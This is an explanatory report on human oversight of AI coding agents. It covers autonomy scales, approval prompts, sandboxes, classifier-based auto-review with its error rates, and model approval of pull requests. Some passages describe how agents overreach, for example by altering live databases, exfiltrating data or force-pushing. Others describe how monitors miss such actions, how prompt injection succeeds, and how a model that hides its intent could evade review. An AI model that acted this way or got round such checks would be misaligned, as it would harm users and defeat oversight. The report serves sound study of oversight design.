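# How much human involvement autonomous coding agents have, and what sets it

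## Coding agents, the steps of a software change, and scales of autonomy

A coding agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to finish a software task, by reading files, running commands and editing code. After each action, the model receives the result, such as an error message or a passing test, and bases its next action on it. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of another action, or when it reaches a limit on time or cost. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* similarly defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

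Older autocomplete programs proposed the next few lines and the programmer accepted or ignored them, so a person saw every line. With an agent, somebody has to choose how much a person sees. Autonomy is how far an agent may act without a person's involvement. People can set it at an unusual number of points in software development, because a change passes through a series of steps before any customer runs it. Programmers built most of those steps long before coding agents existed, to catch one another's mistakes.

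### One change, from request to production

In a hypothetical example, a company uses a program called a billing service to charge its customers' cards each month. Some customers complain that they were charged twice for the same month. This happens because the service sends a charge again when the payment processor is slow to respond, even though the first charge may have gone through. A common remedy is to attach a unique key to each charge so that the processor can recognize a repeat and ignore it.

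First, somebody has to write a specification, a statement of what the fix must do. "Stop the double charges" leaves open whether the service should also refund customers who have already paid twice, and whether the agent may change how the company stores invoices. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani recommends settling such matters in a written contract before every run. The contract covers the goal, the scope, what lies outside the goal, the agent's permissions, a condition for stopping, the evidence the agent must produce, whom to ask for help, and a budget.

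The agent then reads the retry code, writes a test that simulates a slow processor, confirms that the test fails, edits the code and runs the test again. During this work, a person may have to give action approval, which means deciding whether to allow a single action the agent proposes. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Since August 2026, a model has made most of those decisions by default for several classes of subscriber, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The team can also confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its actions can affect, so that test charges in billing work, for example, don't reach real cards.

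When the agent has finished, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes to be checked before they join the main code. The pull request shows each line added or removed and includes a description that the agent usually writes. If the agent describes the work as done, someone or something else still has to test that claim. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) examined 45 real coding-agent sessions and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent verification after the last edit. Of the to-do items that agents marked complete after editing, 57.8% had no proof between the edit and the mark. The sample is small (the 95% interval on the first figure runs from 17.1% to 35.7%), and an unverified edit may still be correct.

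Automated checks, which are tests, builds and scans that run on every change and can block it, do part of that testing. They will detect whether the new key breaks invoice printing if somebody wrote a test for invoices. But suppose the agent's code creates a new key for every attempt instead of reusing one key per charge. If the simulated payment processor in the test checks only that a key is present, every check passes and customers are still charged twice. Code review, in which a person or a model examines the change, is the next chance to catch the error. A reviewer who knows payments would probably ask where the key comes from.

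The merge adds the change to the main code. On hosting services such as GitHub, a team can require review before a merge through a setting called branch protection, which blocks the merge until certain conditions are met. Typically, named checks must pass and someone other than the author must approve the change. The team can also require approval from particular people for particular files, such as the payments group for changes to billing. Administrators can usually loosen these rules or exempt an automated account from them, so a company's most important human checkpoint may depend on a single setting.

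The merge is followed by a staged release, in which the new version handles perhaps one percent of charges, then ten, then all of them. Monitoring tracks duplicate charges, failed payments and complaints throughout. If problems appear, the team can revert the change, which means undoing the merge. This restores the old code, but customers who paid twice in the meantime still need refunds.

At each of these steps, a person can decide, approve, be informed or be absent. Someone who decides makes the choice themselves, while someone who approves accepts or refuses a choice prepared by an agent or another program. An informed person is told about the step, but the work does not wait for them. An absent person is not told and would have to look to find out. Only deciding and approving count as human checkpoints, which are points where work cannot continue until a person responds.

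| Step | Decides | Approves | Is informed | Is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Writes what the fix must do | Accepts the agent's plan | Receives the plan as work starts | Agent takes the bug report and sets its own scope |
| Agent's actions | Chooses each command | Allows or refuses each command | Follows the log | Agent works unwatched |
| Pull request | Chooses what to propose | Clears the agent's draft before it opens | Gets a notice that it is open | Agent opens it for other agents |
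| Automated checks | Chooses which tests must pass | Accepts or refuses a request to waive a failure | Sees the results | Agent writes the tests and reads the results |
| Review | Examines the code and asks for changes | Confirms a model's verdict | Receives a model's findings | A model's verdict stands unread |
| Merge | Merges by hand | Gives the approval that branch protection demands | Gets a notice of the merge | Program merges once checks pass |
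| Staged release | Sets the timing and the share of customers | Permits each wider stage | Sees the release widen | Release widens by rule |
| Monitoring | Chooses the measures and interprets them | Confirms an alarm before anything responds | Receives alarms | Program reads the figures and responds |
| Revert | Judges that the fix has failed and undoes it | Accepts a proposed revert | Learns of the revert afterwards | Program reverts when errors pass a limit |

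A team can use different columns for different steps. A cautious team might decide the specification, let the agent work alone in its sandbox, approve the merge and only receive reports on the release.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading human involvement decades before anyone had a coding agent to supervise. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, dealt with underwater vehicles whose sensors and mechanical arms a person operates from a distance. Steering every movement by hand was slow and error-prone, while a fully autonomous robot was beyond the technology of the time. Between the two lay supervisory control, in which the machine acts alone for short periods under restricted conditions and a person watches intermittently, gives new instructions or takes over. Their table of ten levels ran to three pages. Later writers usually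 reproduce a condensed version, which goes roughly like this:

1. The human makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to object, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always tells the human afterwards.
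8. The computer acts, and tells the human only on request.
9. The computer acts, and tells the human only if it sees fit.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, and ignores the human.

For the merge of the billing fix, level 5 is ordinary branch protection, where the agent's change waits for a person to approve it. At level 6, the change would merge in an hour unless somebody objected. If a busy reviewer does nothing, the change stays unmerged at level 5 but goes through at level 6. The human checkpoint therefore disappears halfway up the scale, well short of full automation.

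The ten levels spread widely, and FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, includes its own list of levels. But the ten levels mostly describe choosing an action and carrying it out, and a machine can also gather and interpret information. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided automation into four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a different level for each. In the billing case, acquisition is collecting the records of failed and repeated charges. Analysis is working out that the retries cause the duplicates. Decision and action selection is choosing a unique key over, say, abolishing retries,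 and implementation is the editing, merging and releasing. A company could fully automate the first two functions and still leave the third to a person.

Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed criteria for choosing a level. The primary ones are automation's effects on the people who work with it, specifically their mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The automation's reliability and the seriousness of its consequences are secondary. Many engineers would put reliability first, but this order rests on the claim that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". If an agent writes all the billing code, the person who approves the merge may in time no longer know the retry logic well enough to spot a misplaced key, a risk that can't be predicted from the agent's accuracy when it was installed.

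*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user's role. An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and executes, and may have no direct way to take control. An approver steps in only when the agent meets a problem it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

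The consultant and approver levels differ less than they seem to. An agent consulting its user on the billing fix would ask how retries should behave, while an agent seeking approval would choose a behavior and ask the user to approve it. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep users from approving actions without properly reviewing them, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. They also concede that the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except in closed environments such as sandboxes and for work so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

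In January 2026, the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed a scale for AI-assisted programming based on the levels of driving automation, best known from the standard SAE J3016. Willison (2026) summarizes it in *The Five Levels* and notes that there are six levels, because the scale starts at zero. Level 0 is "spicy autocomplete". At level 1, the model is like a coding intern, writing unimportant pieces under full human review. At level 2, it is like a junior developer, and a person works alongside it and still checks every line. At level 3, the model writes most of the code and the person becomes a full-time reviewer. At level 4, the person works on specifications and plans, like an engineering manager. Level 5 is the "dark software factory", named after a robot factory that needs no lights. It turns specifications into software without any person reading the code.

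Unlike the other scales, Shapiro's levels suggest that companies progress through them toward the highest one. In a passage quoted in another commentary, also called *The Five Levels*, Shapiro reports watching dozens of companies struggle to use AI to write code, each moving through the same tiers. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one person's acquaintance with firms that had chosen to adopt the technology, and a company's progress through three levels does not show that it will reach the rest.

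### Why one number misleads

Suppose the agent works on the billing fix overnight in its sandbox, and the engineer responsible glances at the log in the morning. The engineer is an observer for the editing. Branch protection then holds the pull request until the same engineer approves it, which makes the engineer an approver for the merge. If the engineer also wrote the specification unaided, they had a third role in that step. Neither a single level nor an average of the levels describes this arrangement.

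One team may approve every command its agent runs and then let changes merge automatically, while another leaves the agent alone and reads every change before the merge. Both could call their setups moderately autonomous, even though the first team is better placed to stop a command that would damage the live database and the second is more likely to notice that the key is different on each attempt.

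Osmani also objects to the single ladder, but because it mixes up how far one agent may go on its own with how many agents are running and who coordinates them. Osmani puts these on separate axes, called agency and orchestration. If ten agents fix ten billing bugs, each may have no more freedom than one agent had before, but the reviewer now has ten pull requests to check. Osmani would set the level of autonomy by asking how quickly people will learn that the agent has gone wrong, how cleanly they can undo its work, and what would prove the work right. By this standard, restructuring a payment engine that has strong tests, agents to review the changes and a clean way to undo them can justify more autonomy than automating documentation that nobody can check against an authoritative answer.

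The comparison is persuasive about tests but somewhat less so about rollback, because in payments the code is the easy part to restore. Phoenix's *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence* goes further and treats the level of autonomy as a property of the repository, where a project's code is stored, rather than of the developer or the model. That fits branch protection and tests, which belong to the repository, but it fits action approvals poorly, since two developers working on the same code can give their agents quite different permissions.

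### Autonomy and capability

All of this assumes that autonomy is distinct from capability, which is what an agent is able to do. Feng and colleagues defend the distinction by describing an agent at all five levels with the same model, tools and surroundings. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day, with nobody watching, has a lot.

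Actual use supports them to some extent. In early 2026 Anthropic compared its own records of Claude Code with an estimate by the evaluation group METR that a model could complete tasks that would take a human nearly five hours. Even at the 99.9th percentile, the agent worked for only about 42 minutes at a stretch. Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison is loose, because METR's estimate measures the difficulty of a task in human time, while the records measure how long the software ran. Differences between users are stronger evidence. Osmani, summarizing Anthropic's research, notes that people with about 750 sessions approved actions automatically more often than people with fewer than 50, and also interrupted more often. A model's capability alone would not explain why experienced users reduced one kind of involvement and increased another.

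Capability still matters, since an incompetent agent is little use if left to work alone. It even affects the results of the test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement round by round until the agent passes, and assigns the level from the least involvement that sufficed. The test therefore measures how much help the agent needs, and would not reflect a company's rule that a person must approve every change to billing, however good the agent is.

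Such rules are in dispute. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. That division might be a stage on the way to Shapiro's dark factory, with people handing over the planning once they trust the agents enough. It might also last in roughly its current form, with people no longer approving commands but keeping control of the specification and the merge, at least where mistakes cost money.

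## Approving an agent's actions while it works

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands before it opens a pull request, and some of them have effects that don't show up in the code. While fixing the double charges, the agent could wipe a shared test database or send customer records to an outside service and still submit a clean fix. Action approval lets a person stop such a command before it runs. Products handle approval in five ways: they prompt the user for every action, let the user list commands that need no prompt, confine the agent to a sandbox, drop the prompts, or have a second model judge each action in the user's place.

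### Prompts, lists, sandboxes and no prompts at all

Under Claude Code's original default, the agent waited while the user read each proposed file change or shell command (an instruction to the operating system) and allowed or refused it. Users accepted 93% of these approval prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the rate at 97%. Anthropic warns of approval fatigue, in which people who face too many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

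A high acceptance rate doesn't prove fatigue. If 20 in every 10,000 proposed commands were dangerous, an attentive user who refused only those would accept 99.8%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests they object when they have something substantial to read. But a plan offers more to disagree with than a command to run the tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

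A user who tires of approval prompts can list commands that the agent may run without asking. For the billing fix, a developer might allow the billing tests. This works as long as the rule is narrow. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) recommends allowing a precise command such as "cargo test" rather than any command that begins with "python", because an agent with the broad permission can write any program and run it. Many users grant the broad permission anyway. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands; 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. *Auto-review* reports a "sizable minority" of such rules inside OpenAI. One configuration file there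 always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with its restrictions switched off.

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, whether or not anyone recognizes the danger. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes Codex's default mode, in which the agent can read files, edit those in the project folder and run routine commands. Any program it starts has the same limits, and it asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond them. The agent can still ruin unsaved work inside the sandbox. Many ordinary tasks also need something outside it. Testing the billing fix against the payment processor's test server, for example, requires network access. For this reason, Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company takes on some of that maintenance when its own staff use Codex. The company makes the sandbox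 mandatory, keeps a list of expected network destinations, and requires approval when the agent tries to reach an unfamiliar one.

Users can also turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with them off by mid-2026, according to Anthropic, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about at least one shell command. A second model that judges each action should therefore be compared both with a person who reads the prompts and with no check at all.

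### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a preview in March. Auto mode is the best documented of these second-model systems, and Anthropic says it sorts each action into one of three tiers.

The first tier contains actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with commands the user has specifically allowed. These run immediately. Auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, since the riskiest commands would otherwise skip the check. The second tier contains edits to files in the project folder. These also run unchecked, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control, which records changes to the code. The third tier contains everything else, including most shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and the launch of further agents. A model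 called the classifier decides whether to allow each one.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, it receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

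The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removes the results because they may contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in a file or web page to hijack the agent. A separate program scans the results for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any. Removing this text also deprives the classifier of some context. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job ID or invented it.

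Suppose the agent cannot reproduce the double charges with test data and tries to alter records in the live billing database. The user's request to stop the double charges does not authorize this, and the classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The classifier blocks the command and returns a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*.

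At launch, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit, because there was no one to prompt. Now the agent keeps working without carrying out the blocked action, so reaching a limit neither stops the run nor brings in a person.

Auto mode blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving its own pull request, and disabling automated checks. At launch it also blocked pushing changes directly to the main branch, but Anthropic now lists this as allowed by default, subject to the hosting service's branch protection. A team that never set up branch protection may therefore have no human check on direct pushes unless it adds a rule that requires an approval prompt.

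### What the error rates amount to

A check of this kind can block harmless actions (false positives) or let dangerous ones through (false negatives). Anthropic tested the full system on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached and either an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

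Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, a sample small enough that a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also include only overreach that somebody noticed, and overreach that people miss may be harder for a model to detect too. The system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

The practical effect of these rates depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous, which nobody has measured well. The table applies the rates to 10,000 actions under three assumed frequencies of dangerous attempts. The range in the third column reflects the uncertainty from the 52 cases.

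| Dangerous actions assumed in 10,000 | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 (0.2 to 0.6) | 40 |
| 20 | 17 | 3 (2 to 6) | 40 |
| 100 | 83 | 17 (9 to 30) | 40 |

In the middle case, about 30% of all blocks are correct. In the first case only 4% are, and a user who sees 24 mistaken blocks for every correct one might well start to override them. Auto mode reduces this problem by sending most blocks back to the agent, which usually finds another approach. The second stage helps much more, because the first stage alone would block 8.5% of the harmless actions, or about 850 in 10,000, though it would miss only 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Anthropic chose to let a larger share of dangerous actions through in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

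In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, one user said "clean up the PR", and the classifier took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

In a later trial, Anthropic directly compared the classifier with people. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

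The gap is too large to dismiss, although the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had less at stake than developers working on their own code and databases. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Its evidence from real use also favors auto mode but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the work they were doing.

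None of this shows that the classifier is better than a careful reviewer. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command, and the company still recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Cursor, Codex and the current defaults

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The 4% is not directly comparable to Claude Code's 0.4%, because it covers only actions that Cursor's sandbox and lists had not already settled, and it includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. Gomes and McPeak give no false-negative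 rate, so their figures don't show how often Auto-review allows dangerous actions.

The two designs also differ in what the classifier can read. Cursor's classifier can open a project's files, so it can check what a script does before the agent runs it. That would help when a command's name doesn't show what it does, but it also exposes the classifier to any hostile instructions in the file. Anthropic avoids this risk by withholding the results of commands from its classifier.

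OpenAI's version, also called Auto-review, reviews only actions that reach outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions inside the company. 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven, which left three for a human to decide. The reviewing model also caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled it, and that it offers little protection against a coding model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

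The choice of agent can matter as much as the check on it. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against several models. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Auto-review. But even without permission checks, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09%, according to Anthropic. Most of the Claude models' resistance in this test therefore came from the models themselves. OpenAI has since changed Auto-review, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

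The main products now differ in who approves an agent's actions by default. Claude Code starts interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan, from version 2.1.283 onward. Anthropic's documentation lists exceptions that start with manual approval, including unattended runs, organizations with its configuration for US health-privacy law, and older models. Cursor makes Auto-review the default for new users. Codex still leaves approval to the user by default. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, describes a starting mode in which the agent works freely inside the project folder but asks the user before going online or leaving the folder. Desktop app users have to enable Auto-review or full access in the settings before they can select either.

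New users of Claude Code or Cursor now have to turn on a setting if they want to decide on each risky action themselves. This default matters because many people never change their settings.

### What people do with the choice

Even before auto mode existed, users could let Claude Code run without manual approval. Osmani's comparison of new and experienced users draws on figures from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approval about 20% of the time, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work it does between starting and stopping), and more experienced users did so in around 9%.

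Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but the evidence for active watching is weaker than it seems. Users who approve every command can redirect the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Turns without approval prompts can also run longer, which leaves more time for something to go wrong, so a higher rate of interruptions per turn need not mean closer attention per minute. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, so they may have differed from other new users from the start.

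Claude Code also involved people by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). For the billing fix, the useful question might be the one about refunds, which the agent would not be prompted to ask by any list of dangerous commands.

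The study covers one company's products from late 2025 to early 2026, and a Claude model did much of the classifying, including the reasons for each stop. The study cannot show whether the agent stopped at the right moments. The product's default has also changed since then. Anthropic says auto mode now nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so some of the stops the study counted may no longer happen.

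Usage records can't show how closely people read an approval prompt before accepting it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of this group also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other respondents was 67%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so we can't assume that people who review code carefully also review actions carefully.

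Across the whole sample, 36% of developers often approved access to the internet or connected tools without close review, and 21% did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice were more likely to approve actions this way. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not aware of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the actions they still had to approve.

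These are self-reports from a sample that was not meant to represent all developers. The 61% includes anyone who often approved even one of seven types of action with little checking, which can be sensible when the command is familiar and harmless. Still, only 20% of respondents kept or checked a log of what their agents did, so few would notice afterwards if a quick approval had been a mistake.

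### What would make developers grant more autonomy

Wu and colleagues also asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom. In 66% of the 175 usable answers, developers asked for reliability, meaning work that is correct, that the agent has checked and that fits the project. In 59%, they asked for at least one of three other things: to see what the agent was doing and why (35%), to limit what it could touch (34%), or to be able to undo its mistakes (19%). A better model would provide the reliability, but the other three depend largely on the product around it, including its logs, permissions and ways to restore what the agent has changed.

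The most common reason developers gave for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while only 34% named a risky or destructive command. A classifier that blocks dangerous commands won't stop a harmless command that serves the wrong goal. To address this, 57% wanted the agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

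*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of 860 Microsoft developers, found similar wishes. They wanted AI tools to have explicit limits on their authority, show where their output came from, signal uncertainty and have no more access than the task required.

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI involved, and sorted 1,535 answers onto a five-level scale of AI autonomy. In 74% of the answers, the developer would let the AI's work take effect only after a person signed off, if at all. In 10%, the AI could act unless somebody objected, and in 16% it could act with minimal human involvement. Compared with writing code, developers accepted more autonomy in testing, review and security work, and less in design and planning.

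Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. Those who identified with a task were less willing to let AI proceed without required approval, while those who found a task mentally demanding were more willing. If these attitudes guide behavior, developers would hand over demanding tasks and keep control of the ones they identify with, which may not be the tasks where mistakes would do the most harm.

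Both surveys found large differences between developers, but they seem to disagree about whether the task matters. Wu and colleagues found that the type of activity explained only 2.1% of the variation in the autonomy people reported granting, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. In the Microsoft data that Choudhuri and colleagues collected, task type clearly predicted people's answers, but task type and all the other measured factors together explained 7% of the variation. Adding an allowance for each developer's general tendency to the statistical model raised that to 49%. Both surveys suggest that if a company leaves permissions to its developers, those permissions will vary widely from one developer to another.

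The Microsoft survey covers one company that strongly favors AI, and it records what people say they would accept. The 74% figure is therefore hard to reconcile with the acceptance rates in Claude Code. Developers can sincerely want the final say and still approve commands they have barely read.

A product could also adapt its prompts to the developer. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that uses a developer's past approvals and refusals to learn when to check in. A small statistical model, separate from the agent, gives each proposed change a score between zero and one. The score is based on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. In a demonstration, changes scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but appeared in a summary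 for later review, and those below 0.20 waited for the developer. Fixed rules, such as never writing to the production settings, apply whatever the score.

In the survey of 21 engineers that preceded Hedwig's design, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Shukla and colleagues then ran a small test in which they gave Hedwig an invented history of a cautious developer's decisions and had it make 11 changes. Another model labelled four of the changes as ones that developer would want to see. Hedwig asked about all four and about two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about two of the four and missed the other two, although the instructions explicitly covered them. With a permissive developer's history, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. Each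 system ran once per condition, and no real developer took part.

A system would also learn less reliably from real developers than from invented ones. If someone approves 97% of prompts by reflex, a system that learns from approvals may learn to ask less often and remove the prompts that deserved a closer look. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might distinguish reflexive approvals from considered ones, but Shukla and colleagues have not yet tested this with people.

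## Reviewing code before it is merged

Once an agent opens a pull request, someone or something has to review the change, which on most teams was a colleague's job. In 2026 GitHub and Anthropic both released tools that let a model approve changes, and Anthropic's Claude Code team now merges some of its own changes without human approval.

### The two jobs of review

Review finds faults before customers run the code, and it spreads understanding of the code through the team. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) separates these two jobs and deals mainly with the first. In the billing fix, the first job is to notice that the agent creates a new key for every attempt. The second is for the reviewer to learn that retries now depend on the key, which they can do even if they miss the fault, and to remember it a year later when the company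 switches payment processors.

Colleagues took on both jobs partly by accident. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) explains that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept pace without anyone planning for it. People also learned how the system worked by reading one another's changes. Branch protection then made review mandatory, and companies came to rely on the recorded approval as evidence of separation of duties, the rule that no one may be the sole approver of their own change.

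Agents write code far faster than people can review it. Wang reports that in the repository that holds most of Anthropic's code, changes merged per day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review duration rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. The second figure is an increase, so it doesn't show what share of pull requests went unreviewed. Reviewers fell behind and code was merged anyway, without any team having to decide to stop reviewing.

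How much is lost without human review depends on the project. Osmani names three factors: how much damage a fault would do, how long the code will be in use, and how many people need to understand it. Someone building a small tool alone has no colleagues to inform, so review only has to catch faults, and good tests may do much of that. A company's billing service needs review both to catch faults and to keep colleagues informed about the code.

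### From comments to approvals

When Anthropic launched its Code Review product in March 2026, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call". Several agents look for bugs in a pull request at the same time, further checks filter out false alarms, and the remaining findings appear as comments ranked by severity. The average review took about 20 minutes. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop*, a playbook for customers, also tells teams to use branch protection that requires approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code.

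In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an interview published in July, Cat Wu described how Anthropic had reduced human code review over more than six months. At first, people reviewed every change. The team then looked for groups of files where Code Review was catching "100% of the issues" and stopped requiring a person to review changes to them. By July, code owners still read every change to the most critical parts of the product, while Claude alone reviewed many changes to its outer layers. Wu said the team was trying to reach a point where people don't need to be in the loop.

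On 1 September, GitHub gave customers a similar option by letting its Copilot reviewer submit approvals that count toward the number a repository requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can forbid it across a company, or allow it in one repository and only for certain file paths. If someone adds code after Copilot has approved, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a person's.

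Anthropic followed on 23 November with Claude Ship, a set of three agents called Code Review, PR Steward and Claude Approvals. *Claude Ship* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the release as catching up with GitHub. PR Steward repairs failing checks and acts on review comments. Claude Approvals applies a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code, and whether Claude may approve it too. PR Steward and Claude Approvals are in beta. A developer can also start the work with the command "/ship". *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) says this command opens the pull request under the developer's name, reviews the code, fixes the findings it judges valid, and then watches the pull request for up to seven days.

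In eight months, Anthropic went from a reviewer that could only comment to one that can approve. GitHub's option is a switch that an administrator can limit by path, while a policy file requires a team to write down which changes need which people. *Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026), an engineer's critique of the product, points out that many teams had never done this and that their whole policy was a setting that required one approval.

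### A sample policy

The following hypothetical policy covers the company with the double charges. Its terms come from Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Approvals*, which calls each required person a "seat".

| Files changed | People needed at first | People needed once Code Review passes | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing code | Two | Two | May comment, never approves |
| Ordinary code | Two | One | Approves once Code Review passes |
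| Test files | One | None | Approves once Code Review passes |

The fix for the double charges changes billing code and a test. When several rules cover a pull request, the strictest applies to all of it, so this one needs two people. If an engineer opened the pull request, that engineer automatically counts as one of the two without approving anything, and a colleague has to be the other. Any colleague will do unless the policy names particular people, so a team that wants someone who knows payments has to write that into the rule.

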